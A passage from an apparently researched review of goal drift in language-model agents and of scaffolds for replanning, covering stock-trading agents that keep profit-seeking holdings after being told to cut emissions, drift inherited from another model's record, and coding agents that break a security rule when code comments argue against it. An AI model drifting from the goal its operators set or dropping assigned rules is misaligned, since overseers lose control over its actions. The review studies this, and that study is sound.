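$$D_{\text{action}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

$$D_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in low-emission stocks after the switch, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks and the tested agent invests 60%, drift through action is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures the agent's failure to sell high-emission stocks.

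One published transcript shows both kinds. The agent correctly noted that it was in the emissions phase. Its $627 million portfolio included about $348 million in high-emission companies, and it sold none of those holdings. It planned to put half its new budget into two oil companies, and failed only because their shares were not for sale that quarter.

### Results by model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, with no drift through action in 240 runs and only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks without pressure to do otherwise, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old holdings it kept. GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both measures after 32 and 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini showed some drift after every length of profit phase and a great deal after 16 quarters. Arguments for profit in emails and news articles made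 the drift worse.

Across models, agents drifted more through inaction than through action. An agent can follow its new goal in every fresh decision and still leave most of its money where it put it while pursuing the old goal.

The agents' own descriptions of their goals mostly matched their behaviour. Sonnet never stated a drifted goal. Without outside pressure, the other models that drifted usually described their goal as a mix of profit and low emissions, and only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone. In one run, when asked to state its goal, GPT-4o reviewed its portfolio and recommended selling its worst polluters.

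For each model and length, all 20 runs continued the same recorded profit phase, so a quirk in that record could affect all of them. The overall trend is more reliable than any one score.

### Imitation or distance

A longer profit phase pushes the instruction further back in the text and also adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Under the same outside pressure, drift was then much lower for all the models, except for Haiku's failure to sell, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

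Next they kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies and tool use with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too. An agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without wanting profit. The results suggest that a long run of examples can override an instruction, whatever the examples contain. The evidence is only suggestive because each correlation with the original results rests on five phase lengths, and most were not statistically significant.

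Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record instead of its own, and Sonnet bought some high-emission stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's record. Most of these differences were not significant either. In the second, Arike and colleagues cleared everything from the context at the switch except the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer rose significantly with the length of the profit phase, so the portfolio's size and complexity cannot explain the trend.

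Imitation also explains why firm wording helped in one setting and not in another. When the agent had a single goal from the start and faced only outside pressure, adding "your one and only goal" to the prompt nearly eliminated drift, because the agent could obey by repeating what it had done before. The same wording was not enough after a temporary goal, when the agent had to act differently from almost all of its recorded behavior. In this respect, the record resembles a habit, which grows stronger with each repetition regardless of reward.

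### Newer models and inherited records

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models with the goals reversed. The agent first had to minimize emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, then maximize profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 quarters. Their score covers the agent's whole portfolio at each step. When all its money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks, so an agent with 80% in old holdings scores 0.8 even if it places every new dollar correctly.

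In a harder version, GPT-4o mini played the first phase and then drifted over the next ten quarters. Another model took over with that record in its context and had ten quarters to recover. The table shows which models stayed close to zero drift after their own first phase, and which consistently returned to zero after taking over.

| Model | Own record, 16 quarters | Own record, 32 quarters | Inherited record, 16 quarters | Inherited record, 32 quarters |
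|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The newer models nearly always recognized that the first phase was over, while GPT-4o mini often did not. When the newer models failed, they usually invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. In one run, Qwen3-235B called two of its low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

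Unclear instructions may be part of the reason agents keep pursuing a finished subgoal. In a related test, Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without a sentence telling the agent to also use money tied up in earlier investments. The sentence made GPT-5 mini recover consistently, but most other models changed little.

Reasoning before acting helped unevenly. With it, Gemini recovered from the shorter inherited record, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Reasoning made a large difference to Sonnet in another test, in which the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing it. Sonnet kept buying oil companies when it didn't reason first, but usually switched when it did, and in one run with reasoning it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Qwen3-235B also missed the change, while the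 GPT and Gemini models followed the new goal with or without reasoning.

A general tendency to obey the system prompt does not explain which models drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it was among the models most prone to drift.

The effect of an inherited record also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents first ranked patients by medical need and then had to put insured patients first. Only Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and an agent can rearrange the whole queue at every step.

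The newest models in these goal-switching tests date from late 2025. A later test found the opposite failure, in which agents give up a means too early rather than too late. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the number was 100. A safeguard that merely discouraged persistence could make this failure worse.

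### Better values than actions

An agent that names the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks might not have worked out that selling is better, or it might have the information and not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models moved through small grids, where they could see only neighbouring squares, and shopped on a simulated website. They often went back and forth between the same places, and in the grids these loops appeared in 33% to 81% of runs, depending on the model.

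The researchers trained a simple linear readout to rank the available actions from the model's internal activations. In the grids, only the readout picked the best move in 34% to 58% of situations, and only the model did in less than 2%. In the shop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%, respectively.

This partly resembles an actor that does not change when its critic is corrected. But the researchers trained the readout on the right answers, so its success shows that the information is available, not that the model uses it as a value. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the choice of action. Another direction, learned from how activations change when the values of actions differ, worked better. Using the readout to detect poor choices and the second direction to correct them raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average shopping reward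 from 0.358 to 0.452.

### A key without a door

In the trading tests, the prompt told the agent to pursue the means. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a means can attract an agent when nothing requires it. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole of a small grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

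When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. But about 97% of all moves were optimal, so detours towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. The researchers don't report how many non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance.

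In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half expected from an agent indifferent to the key. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in a matching grid without the key. The researchers do not report how often it took the same route when the key was absent, so part of the preference could be for the route itself.

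Removing the door is much like change B, which leaves it open. Unlike the Q-learning agent in that case, the language model could see that no door was in the way, and it left the key alone in 83% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the remaining attraction to keys comes from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. But the prompt still included an explanation of how keys and doors work, an instruction to pick up the key before opening a door, and an example grid with both. The model also ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Removing the explanation from the prompt would help show whether the attraction comes from the weights or the context.

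### Preferences over intermediate states

Arghal tests for a means that has lost its connection to the end. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences connect means to ends. They asked models to choose between pairs of described situations and used the answers to assign each situation a numerical utility. For this test they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible outcomes. In one, working hard makes a promotion more likely.

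If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, the utilities of those states should follow from the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the two starting states lead to the good outcome with probabilities of 70% and 20%. Without discounting, the starting states should then be worth 7 and 2. The researchers measured how far each model's utilities were from the best fit of this kind. The gap shrank substantially as models became more capable. The fit was much worse when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely.

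Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models value some states as means to an end. The models' utilities have the structure this would predict, but a stored preference for hard work absorbed from human writing would fit realistic probabilities as well as a value worked out afresh. Telling the two apart would require convincing the model that hard work no longer leads to promotion and checking whether its preference for hard work falls. A model's choices between described situations may also differ from what it does as an agent.

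### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

Arike and colleagues studied only goals supplied in the prompt. Their agents' weights did not change during a run, so if an agent kept pursuing profit after profit had served its purpose, that goal existed only in the run's context, and a new run would start without it. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can stop pursuing a means once it is no longer needed. They are at most an early indicator of intrinsification, which requires the goal to last.

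Goals from training can still influence how agents behave in such tests. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put speed above security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its runs at first but in all of them by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it seldom broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted between speed and security, but like GPT-5 mini it drifted towards privacy when a rule required it to pass on personal data. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy instead.

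A long record therefore influences an agent more in some directions than in others. Developers may welcome some of this drift, since several of the rules called for unsafe code. But the same mechanism could make an agent quick to return to a means that training had taught it to value, and slow to give it up. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers a related hint about persistence. It describes models that had to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and all of them made more attempts for some recipients than for others.

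None of these experiments trained a language model to rely on a means, made that means useless, and then tested whether the model still sought it in a fresh context. The closest case is the small model that learned to choose option A in mathematics and kept choosing it in other subjects after retraining. Clearing the context would not remove such a habit, because it is stored in the weights used in every new run.

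## Replanning and deriving subgoals afresh in language-model agents

A scaffold controls the text that a model reads on each call, so it can delete an old plan, repeat the original goal and prompt the model for a new plan without any training. It cannot remove a habit from the model's weights. Experiments show that replanning often helps agents finish their tasks, but they seldom test whether it makes an agent drop a means that has become useless.

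### A record of what each subgoal is for

A scaffold that ties subgoals to their end could work as follows:

1. It stores the end where the agent can read it but not edit it, and copies it word for word into every planning call.
2. When the agent adopts a subgoal, it writes down which end the subgoal serves and under what condition the subgoal lapses.
3. Before each action, the scaffold checks that condition against the latest observations.
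4. If the subgoal has lapsed, the scaffold deletes it and asks the model to derive a new one from the end and the present state.
5. The agent acts on the subgoal now in force.

In the corridor, the agent would record that it is fetching the key to reach a treasure behind a locked door. The subgoal lapses if the door is open or if the treasure is worth less than about 2.47, because 0.81 × 2.47 is about 2, the reward for leaving. Under change A the treasure is worth less than this, and under change B the door is open, so the agent abandons the subgoal in both cases without a wasted trip. But the agent has to think of these conditions in advance. If it had recorded only the condition about the treasure's value, it would keep fetching the key under change B.

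Existing scaffolds implement parts of this procedure. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes one that keeps the agent's commitments in a store outside the model. With only the store removed, the agent abandoned its plan at essentially every step. Fixing a second kind of drift required moving part of the model's job into ordinary code. The agent succeeded at none of its tasks, so the experiment shows that a store can keep a plan in force, but not that the plan is good.

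Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, give a lapse condition that a program can calculate. Their agent rescues objects from a simulated fire, flood or high wind. A language model lists several objects to fetch, and the agent works through the list without consulting the model each time. The scaffold saves a snapshot of the scene with the list and compares it with the present scene:

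$$\text{staleness} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lambda_i S_i$$

The four S terms measure elapsed time, the agent's movement, changes in the objects and changes in the hazard, and the λs are their weights. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent discards the list and the model writes a new one.

This score measures how much has changed, not whether the reason for a subgoal still holds. It compares each object's visibility to the agent, its location and whether the agent has rescued it. Valuable objects count for more, but a change in value alone adds nothing. Under change A, the treasure stays in place and only its reward falls, so the score's object term would remain at zero. Under change B, the term would rise if the agent could now see the treasure through the open door.

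### With or without the old plan in view

In a light revision, the model amends the old plan using the new observations, while in a fresh derivation it works only from the end, the present state and the available actions.

Suppose the agent's old plan is to fetch the key, go to the door and open it, and change B has left the door open. A light revision may change only the last step, from opening the door to walking through it. The agent can still carry out the other steps and reach the treasure, so nothing looks wrong, but this plan is worth 8.1. A model that derives the plan afresh starts from the treasure and looks for obstacles between it and the agent. It finds none, so it plans to walk straight to the treasure, which is worth 9.

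Light revision is more likely to reach the same answer as fresh derivation if the old plan gives a reason for each step. If the plan says "fetch the key because the door is locked", an agent that sees the door open can notice that the reason no longer holds, which it might miss if the plan said only "fetch the key". But fresh derivation loses any useful fact that only the old plan contained, such as where the key is, so the scaffold should store such facts separately from the plan.

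Several scaffolds let the model see its old plan while it replans. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to keep the steps already taken and selectively modify the later ones. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), the model can start over or continue from its last successful action, but it reads about the failed attempt either way. The scaffold in *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) removes the old plan from the context only after the model has written a new one. None of these studies compares replanning with and without the old plan visible, so the case for deriving subgoals afresh rests on reasoning like the corridor example.

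### What replanning gains and costs

Paglieri and colleagues define the planning advantage as the expected gain in future reward from replacing the old plan:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c,p_{\text{new}}) - V(c,p_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here c is the context, p is a plan, and V is the value of acting with that plan. Under change B, a planner that always finds the direct walk has an advantage of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and one that finds it half the time has an advantage of 0.45. If nothing has changed and the old plan was already the best, the advantage is at most zero.

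The agent should replan when the advantage exceeds the cost:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

These terms stand for the text the model generates, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues model instability as proportional to how often the agent plans, multiplied by how far its plans fall short in quality on average. Frequent planning therefore does the most harm when the plans are poor.

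Three studies varied how often agents replanned. Paglieri and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, without extra training, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In *Efficient Agents* (2025), a team at the phone maker OPPO tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to plan and tested it in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must follow instructions and open locked doors.

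| Task and score | New plan every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 or 5 steps | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, share of maximum reward | 34.9% | Tested, exact score not listed | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| GAIA, correct answers | 53.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% | Not tested |
| BabyAI, success score | 68.2% | 62.6% | 53.3% | Not tested |

In Crafter, agents that planned at every step produced about 38,800 tokens per game, compared with 560 for agents that never planned, and scored barely higher. Agents that planned every four steps did better with 11,500 tokens. A second task, in which agents searched for a route through a partly hidden network, suggests why. Agents that planned at every step returned to the place they had just left more often than any others, as if they kept changing plans. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

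The peak on GAIA is less convincing because it amounts to seven of 165 questions. Replanning less often did not save money. The average question cost $0.71 with a new plan at every step, $0.83 with one every two steps and $0.77 with one every four.

The result on BabyAI was the opposite of the result on Crafter. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the score by 15 points and lengthened the average run from 15.8 steps to 24.5. However, Lu and colleagues had trained this model with updates at every step, so it had no training on the other settings. Their score also appears to include efficiency, which would penalize the longer runs twice. The difference from Crafter would still be expected if frequent planning helps only when the plans are good.

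Deciding when to plan seems to require training. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan always or never. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 example games with plans at varying intervals, and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 38.7% using about 1,700 tokens, slightly better than the much larger model at its best setting. A planning agent trained with reinforcement learning but without the examples scored 21.0%, below the 27.4% of an agent trained not to plan.

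A penalty on plan length made the trained agents plan less, with little effect on their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had begun to plan implicitly, in their weights. Implicit planning uses fewer tokens, but it makes revaluation harder because a scaffold can delete only written plans.

### The price of delay

Crafter pauses during the model's calls, so delay does no harm there. Zheng and colleagues let their simulation keep running. In the fire scenario, GPT-5 rescued 73% of the objects' total value when the simulation waited for it and 35% when it did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77% to 10%. Averaged over all three hazards, the best ordinary language-model agent rescued 25%. An agent that worked through a stored list of subgoals rescued 40%, and one that also checked its current action in the background rescued 44%. An agent can therefore do better by following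 a somewhat outdated plan than by waiting for a new one that arrives too late.

Replanning also gets slower as the record grows. Liu, You and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulated navigation in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*. With eight agents sharing messages, the average planning prompt reached about 39,000 tokens and each replanning call took about 30 seconds. Their controller shortens the prompt and limits how often the agent may replan. It blocks new planning calls for a set number of steps after the last one and keeps each new plan in force for a minimum time. Repeated failures can override both limits.

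A real robot arm picking up fruit succeeded in 8% of attempts with a single plan, 24% with unrestricted replanning, and 40% with the controller. Unrestricted replanning averaged 3.4 replans per attempt, compared with 1.9 with the controller. On a simulated navigation task, by contrast, agents succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they replanned or not.

Requiring a plan to stay in force for a minimum time can also keep an agent pursuing a useless means. If the door opens just after the corridor agent has adopted a plan to fetch the key, the agent must keep to that plan until the time is up. The override for failures would not help, because fetching the key does not fail.

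### Replanning only after a failure

An agent can use less computation by writing a complete plan at the start and replanning only when a step fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this policy with choosing one step at a time. The agents answered questions by calling tools that searched databases or Wikipedia, and a call failed if it returned no valid result. The study tested four models on five sets of questions. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the two policies differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points. Full planning typically used between a third and a half as many input tokens as choosing one step at a time.

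In two of the three exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans on sets of database questions. In the third, Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher working step by step on questions that needed several Wikipedia searches.

Step-by-step agents were sometimes more likely to get stuck. When the search tool could use only the top result, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 67% of the Wikipedia tasks when planning one step at a time, compared with 14% when using full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write all the remaining steps towards the goal prompts the model to change its strategy instead of retrying the last step. They did not test this explanation, but it gives some support to deriving subgoals from the end goal.

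This policy is weak at revaluation because the agent replans only when a step fails. Under change A, the agent fetches the key, opens the door and receives 1. Under change B, it fetches the key and receives the full 10. No step fails in either case, so the agent never replans. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with stable tools and data, where a successful step usually still serves its purpose.

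### Plans that match people's less well

Aghzal and colleagues found that replanning made plans less like human plans but more successful. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's nearest branch and its opening hours. If the agent repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could replan once. It wrote its plans in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems.

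After replanning, the agent's plans exactly matched a smaller share of the steps in the human plans, down from 60.6% to 56.1% for ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL. But the agent completed substantially more of its subgoals and succeeded at more tasks.

Matching measures whether the agent divides up a task as a person would. The human plans did not allow for the obstacles the agent met, so a plan that avoids a troublesome page can serve the end better even though it matches the human plan less closely. The scoring may also have counted finished work as missing, because agents that continued from their last success had to list only the remaining steps. This might explain part of the rise in missing steps in PDDL plans, from 2.2% to 14.5%, although ordinary-language plans showed no such rise.

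Subgoal completion is the share of the agent's own subgoals that it finishes. An agent can raise it by choosing easier subgoals, whether or not they serve the end. Under change A, an agent whose only subgoal was to fetch the key would score 100%. Task success is a closer measure of the end, so its rise is better evidence that replanning helped. The researchers had a language model judge task success from the agent's actions and the final web page.

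### Why a new plan may repeat the old error

The model that writes the new plan usually reads the same history in which the agent drifted from its goal, so the plan may continue the old pattern and begin with the key again. Putting the correct goal at the top of the context may not prevent this, as Menon and colleagues found with two models when they rewrote the system prompt partway through a run. More explicit wording helped some model families, but not all, avoid continuing the drift in another agent's record.

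Clearing the history removes the examples, and in the stock-trading tests, drift after clearing no longer rose significantly with the length of the profit phase. But it matters what the scaffold keeps. Liu and colleagues' method always keeps the beginning of the prompt, which contains the task, and the most recent text, and a trained component selects what else to keep. With four agents, this cut the prompt from about 12,800 tokens to 3,400, while success fell only from 84% to 83%. Random deletion to the same length reduced success to 65%. They did not test whether the method removes or preserves records of an outdated means.

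A new plan also leaves the effects of the old one in place. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes searching backwards through the record for the last run of steps that served the original goal, then listing everything the agent changed after it. Some of those changes may need deliberate repair or a human operator before the agent can continue. The trading agents that bought the right new stocks but kept old ones they should have sold needed such a list.

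The end can also shift if the model restates it from memory. Some trading agents described their goal as a mix of profit and low emissions, and a scaffold that copied this description into the next plan would replace the original goal with the mix. Copying the original wording prevents this within one agent, but when several agents divide the work, each may receive only a subgoal. Shen and colleagues give the example of a verifying agent that puts too much weight on its own aim of accepting only answers beyond doubt. They train a separate steering agent to counter such drift. Telling the verifier what the verification is for could also help, since it would then have a reason to accept an answer that is good enough.

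Even a correct plan may not control what the agent does. With human-written plans, the web agent completed only 36.4% of its tasks, and about a third of its actions had no effect on the page. Much of this was probably because the agent had trouble operating websites, not because it disregarded the plan. In Crafter, a language model judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for good reason. It neither finished the remaining 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

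Lu and colleagues first reward the agent for following plans from a stronger model. Leaving out this stage lowered the average score by about 4%. But an agent trained to follow its plan will also follow an outdated plan more faithfully, so it becomes more important to check for subgoals that no longer serve their end.

### Task success and loyalty to the end

The studies of planning frequency, delay and failure-triggered replanning all measure performance on tasks whose end stays the same. An agent can do well on them and still make short detours for useless keys. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* measures whether an agent keeps to its own plan, not whether it stays loyal to its end. By that measure, an agent that always fetches the key as planned under change B does perfectly. The goal-switching tests do measure loyalty to the agent's end, but they did not vary how often the agent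 replanned or whether it could see its old plan.

An experiment could combine the two by making a subgoal useless partway through a task without causing any step to fail. Researchers could then vary when the agent replans and whether it can see its old plan, and count how many more steps it takes toward the useless subgoal. Agents that replan only after failures should do worst on this test, although they did about as well as the others on Otani and colleagues' questions while using far fewer tokens.

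## How often to revalue, and what it costs

Replanning at every step did not always give language-model agents the best results, and the same trade-off applies to how often an agent revalues its stored values. It acts on stale values if it revalues too seldom and wastes computation on updates that change nothing if it revalues too often. Designers can calculate a sensible interval if they can estimate how often circumstances change and how much worse the agent does when it acts on a stale value.

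### The best interval for a fixed schedule

Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per step. After a change, the agent loses L units of reward per step until it next revalues. The agent revalues every T steps, and each revaluation reduces its reward by C.

A change is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the agent acts on a stale value for T/2 steps on average and loses LT/2. The total cost per step is therefore about

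$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λL/2, is zero:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda L}}$$

With C = 10, λ = 0.001 and L = 2, the best interval is 100 steps. The agent then loses 0.1 per step to revaluation and 0.1 to staleness, or 0.2 in total. If it revalued at every step, it would lose about 10 per step, which is worse than never revaluing, since acting on a stale value loses only 2 per step.

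The interval doesn't have to be exact. Revaluing every 50 or every 200 steps raises the cost per step from 0.2 to 0.25. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the rate of change, misjudging that rate by a factor of four raises the cost by only 25%.

The formula assumes that each revaluation fully corrects the value, that C and L stay constant, and that two changes seldom fall in the same interval. If they often do, the formula overstates the loss, because a second change does not add to the loss from a value that is already stale. An exact calculation for changes that arrive at random shows that no schedule is worthwhile once C exceeds L/λ, the loss over an average gap between changes. In the example, that limit is 2,000.

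C includes computation, delay and any reward the agent gives up while it revalues. Success rates may not reflect C. In one navigation test by Liu and colleagues, agents always reached their goal, yet 85.5% of replanning calls took longer than the 2.5-second limit. In another, shortening the prompts made replanning 2.1 to 2.6 times faster. If C consisted only of delay, this speedup would shorten the best interval between revaluations by about a third.

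### Rare changes with very large losses

Only the product of λ and L matters in the formula, so a rare change with a large loss per step gives the same result as a frequent change with a small one if the product is the same. If a change comes once in a million steps and loses 2,000 per step, the best interval is still 100 steps and the average cost is still 0.2. But when the change comes, the loss averages 100,000 and can reach 200,000.

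Designers who cannot accept such a loss can limit the damage from one change to K by revaluing at least every K/L steps. With a limit of 10,000, the agent revalues every five steps, and the total cost rises tenfold to about 2 per step. If a single wrong action could do irreversible harm, no interval is short enough, so the agent has to check the value before taking that action.

The rate of a rare change is also hard to estimate. After 10,000 steps without one, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is still 3 in 10,000. At that rate, with a loss of 2,000 per step, the best interval between revaluations would be about six steps.

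### Triggers instead of a timetable

A trigger starts a revaluation when something appears to have changed. With the original numbers, a perfect trigger that cost nothing to run would start one revaluation per 1,000 steps. That would cost 0.01 per step, a twentieth of what the best schedule costs. Real triggers raise false alarms and miss some changes.

One possible trigger for revaluation is a large prediction error. Under change A, the corridor agent expects 10 and receives 1, so it revalues after one trip. Noise makes this trigger less reliable. Suppose the agent observes one normally distributed reward per step and revalues whenever a reward is more than two standard deviations from its prediction. About 4.6% of ordinary rewards will set off the trigger, and these false alarms alone cost 0.46 per step, more than twice the cost of the fixed schedule. A threshold of three standard deviations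 cuts the cost of false alarms to 0.027 per step, but the agent will miss more small changes.

Another possible trigger is a staleness score like the one Zheng and colleagues gave their rescue agent, which replanned when the score reached 0.6. Such a score depends on what the agent can perceive. If the agent has no map of the hazard, for example, the score's hazard term is zero, as it would be if the hazard had not changed. The elapsed-time term could trigger replanning on a schedule if its weight were large enough to reach the threshold alone.

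Designers can also announce a change of goal. If they tell the corridor agent that the treasure is now worth 1, it can revalue before making a wasted trip. But this works only for changes that somebody knows about and tells the agent.

### Changes in places the agent does not visit

A prediction error requires an observation, so even the most sensitive threshold misses a change in a place the agent doesn't visit. Change B is one example. Another would be if the reward for leaving rose from 2 to 20 while the agent kept fetching the key. Staleness scores that rely on what the agent perceives miss these changes too.

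A fixed schedule closes the gap only if each revaluation brings in new evidence, because recomputing values from an outdated model repeats the model's errors. The agent therefore needs to schedule an inspection to gather that evidence, and the resources the inspection uses count toward C.

Suppose that trying the locked door takes one step and returns the corridor agent to the entrance. A failed try then leaves the agent with 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 instead of 8.1, a loss of 0.81. Missing an open door loses the agent 0.9 per visit. If someone leaves the door open for good about once in 1,000 visits, and computation adds no loss, the formula gives an interval of 42 visits between tries. The average loss is about 0.04 per visit.

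A slow schedule can also back up a trigger. If a trigger catches 90% of changes in the original example, the schedule has to cover only the other 10%, and its best interval lengthens from 100 steps to 316. Together they cost about 0.07 per step, plus the cost of running the trigger and handling its false alarms. This assumes the scheduled revaluations can find the changes the trigger misses.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

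Researchers studied a similar trade-off in the 1990s as intention reconsideration, the question of when an agent should reopen a plan it has adopted. Many of their experiments used a simulated grid from the 1990 paper *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while holes and other objects appear and disappear.

In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version to compare bold agents, which finish each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which deliberate again at every clock tick. A third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

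Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to replan. Their agents only had to walk to a hole to earn its 10 points. The adaptive agent keeps to its plan as long as

$$\text{distance to its hole} \le \frac{\text{average distance to a square}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}$$

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and two holes have appeared, the agent continues towards a hole up to five steps away and reconsiders if its hole is further off.

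They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps per setting, varying the speed of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to plan from zero to four steps. When planning took no time, bold agents beat cautious ones up to a speed of about 28, and cautious agents did better above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell the most because it planned before every move, which took 80% of its time. The adaptive agent then scored about as well as the bold one while making far fewer moves.

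The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, whereas under the interval formula, a higher revaluation cost means revaluing less often. Schut and Wooldridge say this is because more can change during a longer planning period. However, their rule has no term for the cost of planning, so this result does not show that reconsidering sooner was worthwhile. The bold agent, which reconsidered least, did about as well as the adaptive agent.

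Pollack ran a larger test in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 speeds of change and 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed agent did significantly better at nine of the 11 speeds. As the speed of change increased, its advantage grew and then shrank, but never reversed.

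Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating becomes a greater disadvantage, which favours commitment. But each missed opportunity also matters more, because the agent can complete a smaller share of the available tasks. Unlike Schut and Wooldridge, Pollack found no speed at which caution worked better than commitment, possibly because Pollack's committed agents could still interrupt a plan for an important enough option, while Schut and Wooldridge's bold agents never could.

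### Why plans should resist reopening

The Tileworld experiments grew out of an argument by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Deliberation takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. A plan reduces how much an agent needs to deliberate. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore any option that would make them miss it. If they kept reopening the decision, the plan would no longer save them any thought, so plans should be fairly stable.

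Plans should not be irrevocable, so Bratman and colleagues add a filter override, which reopens a plan when a conflicting option looks important enough. Their example is a robot that brings a new picture tube to repair a computer display. If it finds that someone has merely turned down the contrast, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up is much cheaper than replacing the tube. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, it may deliberate at length and choose a repair that is only slightly better than replacement, not enough to justify the time spent deliberating.

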